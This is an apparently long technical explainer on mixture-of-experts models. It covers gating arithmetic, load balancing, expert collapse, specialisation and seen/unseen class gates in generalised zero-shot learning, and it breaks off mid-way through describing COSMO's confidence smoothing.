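# Mixture-of-experts gating: how inputs reach specialist networks, how this helps with unseen classes, and why it is hard to say which expert decided

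## Experts, gates and the kinds of unseen input

A mixture of experts is a machine-learning model that contains several networks, called experts, and a gate, which scores the experts for each input and sets their weights in the output. Many papers call the gate a router. An expert processes only the inputs the gate sends it, or contributes to the output in proportion to the weight the gate gives it. Despite the name, the definition does not require an expert to specialize in a subject such as cats, French or chemistry. Whether an expert in a trained model has anything like a subject has to be measured.

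Mixture-of-experts models attract interest today mostly because they can store hundreds of experts and run only a handful on any one input, so their size can grow much faster than the computation they need. An older hope is that if separate experts learn separate parts of a problem, one of them, or a blend of several, may already hold what the model needs for a kind of input absent from its training data. Such an input might be an animal species missing from the training images, or a drawing of a familiar species when all the training images were photographs.

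### How the gate weights the experts

For an input x and n experts, the output y is a weighted sum:

y = g₁(x)·E₁(x) + g₂(x)·E₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)·Eₙ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its gate weight, the number that multiplies the output before the addition. The usual gate first computes a score for each expert, sᵢ = wᵢ·x, by multiplying every number in the input by a learned coefficient and adding the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

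gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The weights are all positive and sum to 1. They depend only on the differences between scores, so this kind of gate cannot indicate that an input suits none of the experts.

Suppose a model has three experts, each a complete classifier of animal photographs, and the gate gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0 for one photograph. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the experts' probabilities for a tiger are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the model's probability is 0.665 × 0.9 + 0.245 × 0.4 + 0.090 × 0.2, or about 0.71.

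That is soft gating, in which every expert runs and contributes to the answer. With hard gating, only the expert with the highest score runs, so the answer is that expert's probability, 0.9. Top-k routing lies between the two. The model keeps the k experts with the highest scores, skips the others, and usually rescales the remaining weights so they sum to 1 again. With k = 2, the weights 0.665 and 0.245 become 0.731 and 0.269, and the probability of a tiger is 0.77.

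Published models differ in whether they rescale the chosen experts' weights. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, discarded the low scores first and applied softmax to the rest, which gives the rescaled weights directly. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes a version that applies softmax first and leaves the chosen experts' weights unchanged. In the example, these weights are 0.665 and 0.245, which sum to only 0.910. Later layers in a larger network can adjust to the missing 0.09, but it would be an error in a final class probability. Mu and Lin (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts*, found both orders in wide use. The order matters most at k = 1, because softmax over a single remaining score is always 1, so the gate weight carries no training signal back to the gate.

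### Mixtures and ensembles

An ensemble also combines the outputs of several networks, but its weights are fixed and every member handles every input. If the three animal classifiers formed an ensemble with equal weights, the probability of a tiger would be the average of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.5. The weights would still be one third each for the next photograph. In a mixture, the gate might give the experts scores of 0, 1 and 2 for the next photograph, so the expert that previously had the most weight would have the least.

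Each member of an ensemble usually learns the whole problem and gives a usable answer alone, whereas an expert may be useless outside the inputs that the gate sends it. The distinction is not sharp, because a soft gate whose weights hardly change between inputs effectively produces an ensemble, and some writers count mixtures of experts as a form of ensemble learning anyway. Averaging several networks tends to improve accuracy by itself, so beating a single network does not show that a mixture's gate is useful. Testing that requires comparing the mixture with an ensemble of the same experts with fixed weights.

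### From one gate to a gate in every layer

The idea dates from 1991, when *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, presented a procedure for training many separate networks, each of which learns to handle a subset of the training cases. The whole model consisted of one gate and a row of small experts, whose outputs were combined into one answer. On a task with four vowels and 75 speakers, mixtures of four or eight experts reached the same test accuracy as ordinary networks, 90%, in about half as many passes through the data. During training, Jacobs and colleagues treated the gate weights as the probabilities of picking a single expert at random (hard gating), but they scored the finished system on the weighted average of all the experts (soft gating). The difference was small in practice. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, a companion study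 by Nowlan and Hinton (1991) with ten vowels, reported that the trained gate nearly always gave one expert a weight close to 1.

Shazeer and colleagues used mixtures of experts as components of a larger model rather than as the whole model. They credit Eigen and others with proposing in 2013 to place several mixtures, each with its own gate, inside one deep network, and they added top-k routing to reduce computation. Their language models had up to 137 billion parameters and selected experts separately at each position in the text. One model with 4,096 experts, four of which ran at a time, had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) than baseline models that used about the same computation.

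Shortly afterwards the transformer became the standard design for language models, and the mixture moved into it. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, its hidden state. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. Designers usually replace the feed-forward part with a set of experts and a gate, as Mu and Lin describe. The layer then adds its result to the hidden state h and does not overwrite it. In the form given by Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, the step is

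new h = h + Σ gᵢ(h)·Eᵢ(h), summed over the selected experts.

By the last layer, the hidden state is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the attention layers and experts have added. An expert in a mixture of whole classifiers outputs something a person can read, such as a probability of 0.9 for "tiger", whereas an expert inside a transformer outputs a vector whose effect on the prediction depends on later layers. That vector also changes the scores that later gates compute, because those gates take the hidden state as input.

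Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a language model with 52 layers, 49 of which have 256 experts each and a gate that selects eight. A single token therefore passes through 392 experts, and each of those 49 layers has about 400 trillion possible sets of eight. The model has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion for any one token. Unlike the textbook gate, Beam's gate uses a sigmoid function to map each score separately to a number between 0 and 1, and the model then rescales the eight selected values. Beam also rescales the running sum in the hidden state so that it does not grow with depth.

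DeepSeek (2026) departed further from the standard recipe in its V4 models. The larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. In the first several layers, a fixed hash function assigns experts based only on the token's identity, so "bank" goes to the same experts in a text about rivers as in one about loans. Some experts run on every token without being selected. DeepSeek also replaced the plain addition with a learned mixing of several parallel hidden states. A method that explains predictions by splitting the final hidden state into a simple sum of expert outputs would need reworking for such a model.

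Mixtures of experts now dominate among large language models, as far as outsiders can tell. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, noted that the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's rankings were all mixtures of experts. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that model as one too. The top-ten count leaves out several leading developers that do not publish their designs.

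In this literature, "expert" can also mean a separate full-sized model. DeepSeek and Reflection AI train such models for areas such as coding or safety, then merge them into a single model. These experts have subjects because their developers chose the training data. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts behind a gate, and any specialisation they show develops during training.

### Why training spreads the load

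Unless something counteracts it, a gate tends to send most inputs to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues explain that an expert that gets slightly more inputs early on learns faster, so the gate scores it higher and sends it even more. Researchers did not treat this as a problem in the small mixtures of 1991. Jacobs and colleagues found that all but two or three experts ended with weights of practically zero, and Nowlan and Hinton credited this pruning with part of their system's good performance on new speakers. In a model with thousands of experts, the same tendency wastes most of the parameters. It also slows computation, because the experts sit on different chips and a layer cannot finish before its busiest expert does.

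The remedy is load balancing, which pushes the model during training to spread inputs evenly across the experts. Shazeer and colleagues added up each expert's gate weights over a batch of inputs and penalised the model for unevenness in these totals, measured as the squared ratio of their standard deviation to their mean. For three experts with totals of 80, 15 and 5, this measure is about 1, and it falls to zero when the totals are equal. They also needed a second penalty, because experts with equal totals can still receive different numbers of inputs. For example, one may receive a few inputs at high weight while another receives many at low weight.

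Newer models mostly adjust the selection directly. In Beam, each expert has a bias. The model adds this bias to the expert's score when picking the top eight, but computes the gate weights from the original scores. In the three-expert example, a bias of 1.5 for the neglected third expert would change the selection scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 2, 1 and 1.5. Top-2 routing would then pick the first and third experts, with weights of 0.881 and 0.119 computed from their original scores of 2 and 0. By the end of pretraining, the busiest expert in a Beam layer handled on average 1.04 times an even share of the load.

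Such figures are evidence only of efficient use. A gate that picked experts at random would also balance the load evenly, and Li cautions that even loads need not mean useful specialisation. Balancing can also work against specialisation. If 60% of the images in a collection show dogs and each of three experts must take exactly a third of the images, nearly half the dog images must go to experts other than the one for dogs. So the gate's choice of expert for an image or token partly reflects how loaded the experts were during training, which makes the choice harder to interpret.

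### Four kinds of unseen input

In papers on how mixtures of experts handle new inputs, "new" has at least four meanings. Suppose a classifier has learned from labelled photographs of forty kinds of animal, including tigers, horses, zebras and giraffes.

An **unseen class** is one for which the model has no labelled training examples. Here it is the okapi, which the model must recognise from a description that lists a brown body, striped legs and large ears. The forty animals with labelled examples are seen classes. To name the okapi in a new photograph, the model has to find the stripes and brown coat, features it learned from zebras and horses, and match them to the description.

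**An unseen combination of known parts.** Here the label has two parts, an animal and an activity. Training included swimming tigers, sleeping tigers and sleeping horses, and the test photograph shows a swimming horse. The training set has examples of horses and of swimming, but none of the two together.

In an **unseen task**, the photograph shows ordinary zebras, but the model must count them or judge whether one is lame, instead of naming the species.

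**A known class in an unseen domain.** A domain is a way the same classes can appear. For example, the task is still to identify an animal's species, and the animal is a tiger, but the image is a pencil sketch or was taken at night by an infrared camera.

An unseen class is much like an unseen combination when the class is described by a list of attributes, since an okapi is then a new combination of stripes, coat and ears. The two differ in how fully the parts determine the label. "Swimming" and "horse" fully determine the label "swimming horse", whereas several species might fit a short list of attributes, and the model has to pick one. The four kinds of unseen input can also occur together, as in a sketch of an okapi. The common term "out-of-distribution input", meaning an input unlike those the model was trained on, doesn't fit all four equally well, since the zebra in the counting task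 is an entirely familiar input.

Success on one kind of unseen input is weak evidence of success on another, because each kind requires something different to carry over from training. A classifier that relies on outline and ignores colour and texture may do well on sketches of tigers, but if its outputs cover only forty species and okapi is not among them, it cannot label an okapi, however good its features are. A classifier that matches coat colour and markings to descriptions may identify the okapi in a photograph but fail on a pencil sketch of a tiger, which lacks colour. Some of these requirements conflict. Training a model to ignore image style helps with new domains but destroys the information needed for a new task such as telling photographs from drawings. Similarly, training a network only to name species does not require it to encode how many animals are in the picture.

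For a new domain, the gate should give the sketch of a tiger roughly the same weights as a photograph of one. For a new task, it should give the same photograph different weights when the question changes. It cannot do this if it receives only the photograph, because identical inputs produce identical weights. A swimming horse may need both an expert that learned about swimming and one that learned about horses, but hard gating in a single layer runs only one of them. With an okapi, the gate may select suitable experts and the model may still fail at the later step that compares their output with the description.

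In an early experiment, Nowlan and Hinton trained mixtures on recordings of ten vowels by 65 speakers and tested them on ten other speakers, so each new voice was something like a new domain for known classes. The inputs were two resonance frequencies per vowel. The mixtures misclassified 15.1% of the test vowels, against 23.3% for single networks. When the input also included the speaker's category (male, female or child) and frequency range, the error rates were 6.2% for the mixture and 16.1% for the single network. The gate does not account for all of this wider gap, because this mixture was trained in stages, by a procedure that the researchers found difficult to apply to a single network. The test used only the ten vowels from training, so it did not measure performance on unseen classes.

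Even for new speakers, the outcome depended on what the gate received. In one version, its input was a code for the individual speaker, which new speakers lacked. Nowlan and Hinton therefore used three labelled vowels from each new speaker to choose an expert, then tested that expert on the speaker's other 17 recordings. The error was 6.4%, about as low as in the version with categories and ranges, which needed no labelled vowels from new speakers.

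## Why experts specialise, and why that could help with new inputs

When one network learns several different subtasks with the same weights, a change that helps with one can undo progress on another. Jacobs and colleagues proposed separate experts as a remedy for this interference. If only one or two experts handle an input, an error on it changes only their weights and the gate's. This requires the experts to divide the subtasks among themselves, which they learn to do by competing during training.

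### Competition and responsibility

Some ways of training a mixture produce little competition between experts. If the training error compares the correct answer with the weighted sum of all the outputs, each expert has to correct the errors the others leave, and many experts contribute to every input. Jacobs and colleagues avoided this by using their random choice of a single expert and training the model to make the correct answer as probable as possible under that choice, so each expert has to give the whole answer by itself.

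Under this rule, how much an expert learns from an input depends on its responsibility for that input:

rᵢ = gᵢ·Lᵢ / (g₁·L₁ + g₂·L₂ + … + gₙ·Lₙ)

Here gᵢ is the gate weight of expert i, and Lᵢ is its likelihood, the probability it gives to the correct answer. Jacobs (2008), in *Mixtures-of-Experts*, derives the formula from Bayes' rule. The gate weight is the probability that expert i is the right one, given only the input. The responsibility is that probability updated using the correct answer.

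Suppose two experts have equal gate weights of 0.5 for a photograph of a tiger, and they give "tiger" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.4 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives responsibilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Training moves each expert's gate score in proportion to its responsibility minus its gate weight, which is +0.3 for the first expert and −0.3 for the second. Changing the scores by exactly those amounts would give new gate weights of 0.65 and 0.35. If the same photograph appeared again, the responsibilities would be 0.88 and 0.12, even if neither expert had improved. The first expert would probably have improved more than the second, because responsibility also scales how much each expert learns.

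The likelihood term matters most early in training, when the gate still weights the experts about equally. Suppose two experts with equal gate weights miss a target number by 1.5 and by 3. Jacobs and colleagues considered a simpler rule, which minimises the average squared error of the randomly picked expert. It would push the two outputs towards the target with strengths of 1.5 and 3, so the worse expert would learn faster and the two would grow alike. With responsibilities, the strengths are about 1.45 and 0.10, so the better expert's lead grows.

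In the four-vowel experiment of 1991, the vowels formed two easily confused pairs. At first every expert moved towards the best single boundary for all four vowels. Then some experts began to receive more of their error from one pair than from the other, and the experts diverged. In one run, a single expert handled the first pair, while two others together approximated the slightly curved boundary between the vowels of the second.

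How the experts divide the inputs also depends on what the gate receives. In the ten-vowel study by Nowlan and Hinton, a gate that received only resonance frequencies divided the recordings by tongue position, and one expert handled all four front vowels in every run. When the gate received the speaker's identity instead, the experts divided the speakers among themselves. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children.

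### Expert collapse

The same feedback can lead the gate to give nearly all its weight to one expert or a few, which is called expert collapse. Load balancing counteracts this tendency. A single expert gets nearly all the weight if the one that does best on tigers is also slightly better than the others on horses and zebras. Experts divide the data only if different experts do best on different inputs.

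A collapsed mixture recovers slowly, even when a neglected expert has become the better one. Suppose the better expert gives "tiger" a probability of 0.8 but has a gate weight of only 0.001, while the other expert gives it 0.2 and has a weight of 0.999. The better expert's responsibility is 0.004, so the push on its score is 0.003, a hundredth of what it was when the weights were equal. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analysed this effect for models trained on squared error. They found that, with two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one, recovery time grows in inverse proportion to the starting weight, so an expert that starts at 0.001 takes about ten times as long to recover as one that starts at 0.01. They also proved, for a simplified model in which the experts keep learning, that every expert's weight eventually settles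 above zero.

Top-k routing makes this problem worse because an expert gets no training signal from an input that the gate doesn't send to it. Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the gate scores before picking the top k, so that lower-scoring experts are sometimes chosen.

### When a division pays off

In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) proved that on one kind of artificial data, ordinary training leads experts to divide the task in a way that a comparable single network cannot match. Each input belongs to one of several clusters and is made up of patches. One patch marks the cluster. Another contains a pattern specific to that cluster, and the pattern's sign, plus or minus, gives the label. A third is a decoy, which contains another cluster's pattern with a random sign. The rest are noise. Only the marker distinguishes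 the real pattern from the decoy.

On such data, any network that scores each patch separately and adds the scores misclassifies at least one input in eight, provided the decoys are as strong as the real patterns. For example, suppose there are two clusters, A and B, and an input contains A's pattern with a plus sign and B's with a minus sign. Its label is positive if the marker is A's and negative if the marker is B's, so A's marker needs a higher score than B's. If both patterns change sign, the labels do too, and A's marker needs the lower score. Fixed scores can't meet both requirements, so the network gets at least one of the four combinations of signs and marker wrong. The two patterns have opposite signs in half of all inputs, and the network misclassifies at least a quarter of those, or an eighth of the total. An ensemble of such networks has the same limit, because it also only adds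 up scores for patches.

Chen and colleagues proved that a mixture of these same small networks, with one expert chosen per input, reaches almost zero error. At first, the gate sends inputs to experts nearly at random, and each expert becomes good at the cluster whose pattern its random initial weights most resembled. The gate then learns the markers and sends each cluster to experts that are good at it. In an experiment with four clusters and eight experts, the mixture classified 99.5% of test inputs correctly, compared with 79.5% for a single network with the same total number of filters. Quadrupling the single network's filters did not help. In one run with perfect accuracy, four experts each received exactly one cluster and the other four received no inputs.

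The proof needs strong assumptions. All the patterns and markers are at right angles to one another, and the experts cube the outputs of their filters. The training procedure also gives every expert updates of the same size however few inputs it receives, which by design removes much of the feedback that causes collapse. The single network used for comparison is weak, since a deeper one could learn to respond to a pattern differently depending on the marker. The test inputs come from the same clusters as the training inputs, so the theorem does not cover unseen classes or domains. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, reached a similar conclusion for predicting numbers instead of labels. They found that a mixture detects the clusters that a plain network misses.

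Chen and colleagues also tested mixtures on real images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, mixtures did no better than single networks (95.3% against 95.5% accuracy for the strongest design). They then changed the task to judging whether a photograph had been rotated by 30 degrees, expecting the original classes to act as clusters. On this task the mixture scored 92.6% and the single network 88.2%. The mixture was much larger, since each of its four experts had the same design as the single network, and this may explain part of the gain. Size probably does not explain all of it, because the same extra parameters did not improve results on the original task.

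### What the gate can separate

The usual gate is linear, so the scores of two tokens with hidden states h and h′ differ by P(h − h′), where P is the matrix of the gate's coefficients. Tokens with close hidden states must therefore get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) make this precise in the first proposition of *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They take the distance between the two hidden states along the main directions in which the data vary, and multiply it by a factor for how strongly the gate responds to those directions. The distance between the tokens' scores is at most this product plus a remainder that is usually small. They confirmed the pattern in the middle layers of five models.

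Their abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar use of experts, but their proposition proves only sufficiency, and their own measurements include many pairs of tokens with very different hidden states and nearly the same scores. Even similar hidden states can lead to different experts when two experts are almost tied at the cut-off, because a tiny difference in scores then changes which one runs. Chen and colleagues had to work around this problem in their proof.

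If Wang and colleagues are right, specialisation depends mostly on the earlier layers, because they determine which inputs have similar hidden states. The gate can only divide inputs by the hidden states it receives. Similarity between hidden states need not match human categories, and the same study found the resulting divisions hard to interpret.

The second proposition concerns load balancing. Suppose all tokens share a component that adds 3 to the first expert's score and nothing to the others'. This makes every token more likely to go to the first expert, and the balancing loss penalises the model for it. The penalty disappears if the shared component adds the same amount to every score, since softmax depends only on differences between scores. Wang and colleagues showed that a gate trained on balancing alone, with small scores, must end up nearly ignoring directions that all inputs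 share. A real gate also learns from the main task, so they expect it to reduce the influence of these directions but not eliminate it.

They found signs of this in models trained with a balancing loss, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but not in Moonlight and Trinity Mini, which were trained without one. The difference may not be due to the balancing loss, because Moonlight and Trinity Mini also used a different optimiser. In Trinity Mini, the hidden states also did not grow more alike with depth, so its gates had less to suppress.

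Whether the load counts as evenly shared depends on which inputs the balancing loss compares, as *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with experiments. Large-scale training splits each batch into small portions that different chips process in parallel, and common training software balances the load within each portion. A portion may hold only a few texts, all of them computer code. Balancing within that portion forces the gate to spread code evenly over all the experts, whereas balancing over the whole batch allows one expert to process much of the code as long as others process more of the law or literature.

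Qiu and colleagues trained language models both ways. In a model with 15 billion parameters, balancing over 512 sequences of text instead of 16 lowered perplexity from 5.78 to 5.60 and raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 48% to 54%. To check whether the larger sample helped only by giving a steadier estimate of the load, they ran a control on a smaller model. They computed the load from tokens drawn at random from the whole batch, using only as many as a small portion contains. Perplexity was 8.04, the same as with whole-batch balancing, compared with 8.17 with small portions. The improvement therefore came from the variety of the texts and hardly at all from the number of tokens.

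Experts also specialised more by subject with whole-batch balancing. When balancing was applied to small portions, no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. With whole-batch balancing, many experts received more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. These figures only count where tokens go, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate specialisation more rigorously. Scores improved alongside specialisation, but the experiments do not establish that one caused the other. Switching to whole-batch balancing after a tenth of the training recovered only about half of the benefit, which suggests that much of the division between experts forms early.

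### Does a learned division beat the alternatives?

Researchers can test a learned division by comparing it with one that people impose. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) did this in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. A shared encoder compressed simple drawings of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils, and each expert was a decoder that turned the numbers back into a drawing. In one version the gate learned from labels to send each category to its own expert, and in the other it learned without labels.

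The version without labels reconstructed test drawings better, with an error of 15.7 compared with 16.6. However, its best result came with about seven experts, and the version with labels had five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the routing. Cats drawn as a bare face went to an expert for faces, and a model with 23 active experts had separate ones for horizontal, vertical and slanted pencils. Nikolic and colleagues also report that a simple linear classifier predicted the chosen expert from the compressed image more accurately (93.4%) than the category (85.1%). But the gate chooses from that same compressed image, and its training rewarded clear-cut choices, which weakens this evidence.

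A side experiment tested more directly why dividing the data helps. A single decoder trained on all five categories had an error of 24.0. When it was trained on one category at a time, with the same total number of drawings, its error averaged 18.4, nearly as good as the 17.7 it reached with twenty times as much data. Narrower data are easier to learn, at least for small decoders that reconstruct drawings.

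Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, compared mixtures with an ordinary network of the same size on CIFAR-10. The models shared the same kind of image-processing network and differed only in the final classifier, which was either one wide network or eight narrow experts. Accuracy was 87.9% for the ordinary network and 88.2% for the mixtures, with either soft gating or top-2 routing. They gave no error bars. The difference may well be chance, since accuracy typically varied by 0.3 to 0.7 points in Chen and colleagues' repeated runs on the same images.

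Yet the experts had specialised, with most responding mainly to one or two classes and one or two responding to many. Experts can therefore specialise clearly with little or no gain in accuracy. Rokah and colleagues suggest that the images were too uniform and the experts too thin for dividing the work to matter much. Neither their study nor that of Nikolic and colleagues included an ensemble of the same experts with fixed weights, and neither tested inputs from new classes.

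### From specialisation to new inputs

An argument has to bridge the gap between these results and the hope that mixtures will handle unseen inputs. It rests on three premises:

1. A new input consists of parts that occurred in training.
2. Particular experts match those parts.
3. The gate recognises the parts in the new input and gives weight to the matching experts.

If all three hold, and the model can combine the experts' outputs, a mixture could recognise an okapi by using what some experts learned from zebras and others from horses. A single network may also reuse familiar parts, so the case for preferring a mixture depends on the older claim that separate experts learn those parts with less interference.

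The premise about familiar parts is about the data, so it can fail with any model. The description of a new species may include a feature that no training animal had. Parts can also look different in combination. For example, the legs of a swimming horse look little like those of a standing one. A direct test would give a classifier the correct list of familiar parts for each new image, marked by a person. If it still confused the okapi with other species, the parts would not be enough to tell them apart.

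Whether experts match parts has to be tested on the trained model. If one expert seems to handle stripes, but removing it harms the recognition of striped animals no more than that of plain ones, the apparent match is not real. The evidence so far is mixed. In Nikolic and colleagues' work on drawings, the experts followed visual form across categories, as the argument requires. Those of Rokah and colleagues mostly followed whole classes, and an expert for zebras may be of no use for stripes on another animal. The theory of Chen and colleagues offers less support than it first appears to, because each input belongs to a single cluster and the pattern from a second cluster serves only as a distraction. Their experts succeed by ignoring that pattern, whereas recognising an okapi requires combining parts from several sources.

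The premise about the gate is the hardest to satisfy, because training doesn't check the gate's choices on new kinds of input. Responsibilities depend on the correct answer, so they guide the gate only on labelled training examples. Wang and colleagues' first proposition helps when a new input's hidden state is close to familiar ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the gate will choose well when the hidden state is far from all of them. In their tests, gates gave less decisive scores to scrambled text.

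To falsify this premise, one could keep the experts fixed and replace the gate's choice with a better-informed one. If the right experts then handle the new inputs well and the gate's own choices do not, the gate is at fault. It is fairer to pick an expert using a few labelled examples and test it on others than to pick the best expert for each input after seeing its label, because with many experts, one is often right by luck. Nowlan and Hinton did essentially this with a few labelled vowels from each new speaker. The low error rate suggests that the experts could already handle the new voices, but labelled examples were needed in place of the gate to choose among them.

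## A gate between seen and unseen classes

Training cannot check which expert a gate picks for a class with no labelled examples, such as the okapi, so researchers in image classification gave the gate a simpler job. Their gate only estimates whether an image belongs to a class with labelled examples. If so, the image goes to an expert trained on those examples. Otherwise, it goes to a second expert, which identifies the class by matching the image to descriptions. People decide in advance what each expert is for, so the experts do not have to compete to divide the data.

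Such a gate is useful in generalised zero-shot learning, where a test image may come from a seen or an unseen class and the model is not told which. In zero-shot learning, an older and easier task, every test image comes from an unseen class, and the model chooses only among those classes.

### Why a single classifier favours seen classes

Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, measured how much easier the older task is, in which a model chooses only among unseen classes. They used Animals with Attributes (AWA), which has 30,475 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and lists 85 attributes for each kind. Forty kinds had labelled training photographs and ten had none. Their strongest method computes a score for each class from its attributes and picks the highest. It named 73.4% of the photographs of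 unseen classes correctly when choosing among those ten classes, but only 0.4% when choosing among all fifty, because it assigned almost all of them to seen classes. Its accuracy on photographs of seen classes was 81.0% whether it chose among the forty seen classes or all fifty. Four other methods scored between 0.3% and 9.5% on the unseen classes when choosing among all fifty.

The bias comes from the training examples. The model learns from photographs of tigers and zebras to give "horse" a low score for those animals, but its training set has no photographs of okapis. An okapi looks somewhat like a horse, so "horse" scores high. The score for "okapi" rests on a description alone, without any training photographs to raise it. When Chao and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled examples of every class in another data set, simply picking the highest score worked well, so the number of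 classes does not explain the bias.

Averaging the two accuracies, 81.0% and 0.4%, would give 40.7% and hide this failure. Researchers therefore report harmonic accuracy, which is 0.8% here and is calculated as 2SU/(S + U), where S is the accuracy on seen classes and U is the accuracy on unseen classes.

### The split and the first gates

Every class is either seen or unseen, so the probability that an image belongs to class y splits exactly:

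p(y) = p(y | seen)·p(seen) + p(y | unseen)·p(unseen)

All these probabilities depend on the image. The expert for seen classes gives p(y | seen), the probability of y if the image shows a seen class. The other expert gives p(y | unseen). The gate gives p(seen), and p(unseen) is 1 minus that. The second term is zero for a seen class such as "horse", and the first is zero for an unseen class such as "okapi". The formula describes a mixture of two experts in which the gate weights are the probabilities that the image shows a seen or an unseen class.

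In *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer*, Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues (2013) wrote the prediction in this form and used a hard gate. They left two of CIFAR-10's ten classes out of training. Their model maps each image to a point in a space of word vectors, which are lists of 50 numbers computed from the contexts in which words occur in Wikipedia. Pictures of dogs land near the word "dog". When cats were left out of training, pictures of cats landed near "dog" and "horse" and far from "car".

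The gate places a bell-shaped distribution around the word for each seen class and computes how probable the new point is under all of them together. If the probability falls below a threshold, the model treats the image as an outlier and picks the unseen class whose word is closest. Otherwise, an ordinary classifier picks a seen class.

Moving the gate's threshold to raise accuracy on the seen classes lowers it on the unseen ones. When accuracy on the seen classes was 70%, accuracy on the unseen ones was between 15% and 30%, depending on which two classes were left out of training. Guessing would give 10%. The model also made errors that did not come from the gate. With cats and dogs both left out, it could hardly tell them apart even when it had only those two names to choose from, because none of the other eight classes was similar enough to either. With cats and trucks left out, it did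 well on the same test because it had trained on dogs, which are similar to cats, and cars, which are similar to trucks.

Chao and colleagues proposed a simpler correction, calibrated stacking. It keeps the single classifier and subtracts a constant, γ, from the score of every seen class before picking the class with the highest score. If the seen class "horse" scores 0.8 and the unseen class "okapi" scores 0.5, a γ of 0.4 lowers "horse" to 0.4, so the classifier picks "okapi". If γ is very large, the classifier never predicts a seen class. In practice, researchers choose γ by testing on classes withheld from training.

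Calibrated stacking has no separate gate, but Chao and colleagues pointed out that it is equivalent to a hard one. The model predicts an unseen class exactly when the best unseen score minus the best seen score is greater than −γ. This difference serves the same purpose as Socher and colleagues' outlier score. To compare the methods, Chao and colleagues plotted unseen against seen accuracy for every threshold and measured the area under the curve, which would be 1 for a perfect model. On AWA, the area was 0.583 for calibrated stacking and 0.424 for the better of two outlier detectors. They suggest that outlier detectors do worse because they model the seen classes as a single group and lose the differences between them.

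Adjusting the threshold cannot make up for poor class descriptions, however. With word vectors as descriptions, the area was only 0.04 on 2,000 ImageNet classes, half of them unseen. When Chao and colleagues replaced each word vector with the average image features of about 100 photographs of the class, the area rose to 0.25. Classifiers with labelled examples of every class reached 0.35, so about two thirds of the shortfall came from the descriptions.

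### A soft gate trained on held-out classes

Atzmon and Chechik (2018), in *Adaptive Confidence Smoothing for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, built COSMO, a model with a soft gate, so both experts process every image. The expert for seen classes is a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) that takes image features from a pretrained network. The expert for unseen classes is usually LAGO, their earlier model, which estimates class probabilities from attributes.

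A gate that separates seen from unseen classes needs training examples of both, but unseen classes by definition have no training images. COSMO therefore holds out some of the seen classes. On AWA, it trains the experts on 27 of the 40 seen classes and uses the other 13 in place of unseen classes when training the gate.

Because of this substitution, the second expert assigns probabilities to the held-out classes while the gate is trained, but to ten different classes in the final test. The gate therefore cannot use an input tied to one class, such as "the probability of an okapi". COSMO instead sorts each expert's probabilities and passes only the K highest to the gate, without the class names. With K = 3, the inputs might be 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10 from one expert and 0.90, 0.05 and 0.02 from the other. These inputs show only how confident each expert is and how quickly its probabilities fall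 down the list.

The gate is a logistic regression with 10 to 50 weights. Atzmon and Chechik tuned two other parameters, which shift the gate's output and make it more or less decisive, to give the best harmonic accuracy on validation data. They then retrained the experts on all the seen classes without changing the gate. The method therefore assumes that the retrained experts show the same patterns of confidence as the old ones.

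### Smoothing the less relevant expert

Soft gating brings back a problem that hard gating avoids. An expert has to distribute all its probability among the classes it covers, even when the image shows none of them, and classifiers tend to put most of it on one or two classes. Given a photograph of a tiger, an expert for unseen classes may assign a high probability to okapi.

Suppose there are 40 seen and 10 unseen classes, and the photograph shows a tiger. The gate estimates p(seen) at 0.65. The expert for seen classes gives "tiger" a probability of 0.45, and the expert for unseen classes gives "okapi" 0.90. Plain mixing yields 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.293 for "tiger" and 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.315 for "okapi". The model therefore answers "okapi", even though the gate correctly gave the seen classes the higher probability.

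COSMO first blends each expert's probabilities with an even spread over that expert's classes. The less relevant the gate takes the expert to be, the more of the even spread goes in:

p′(y | seen) = p(seen)·p(y | seen) + p(unseen)·(1/40)

p′(y | unseen) = p(unseen)·p(y | unseen) + p(seen)·(1/10)

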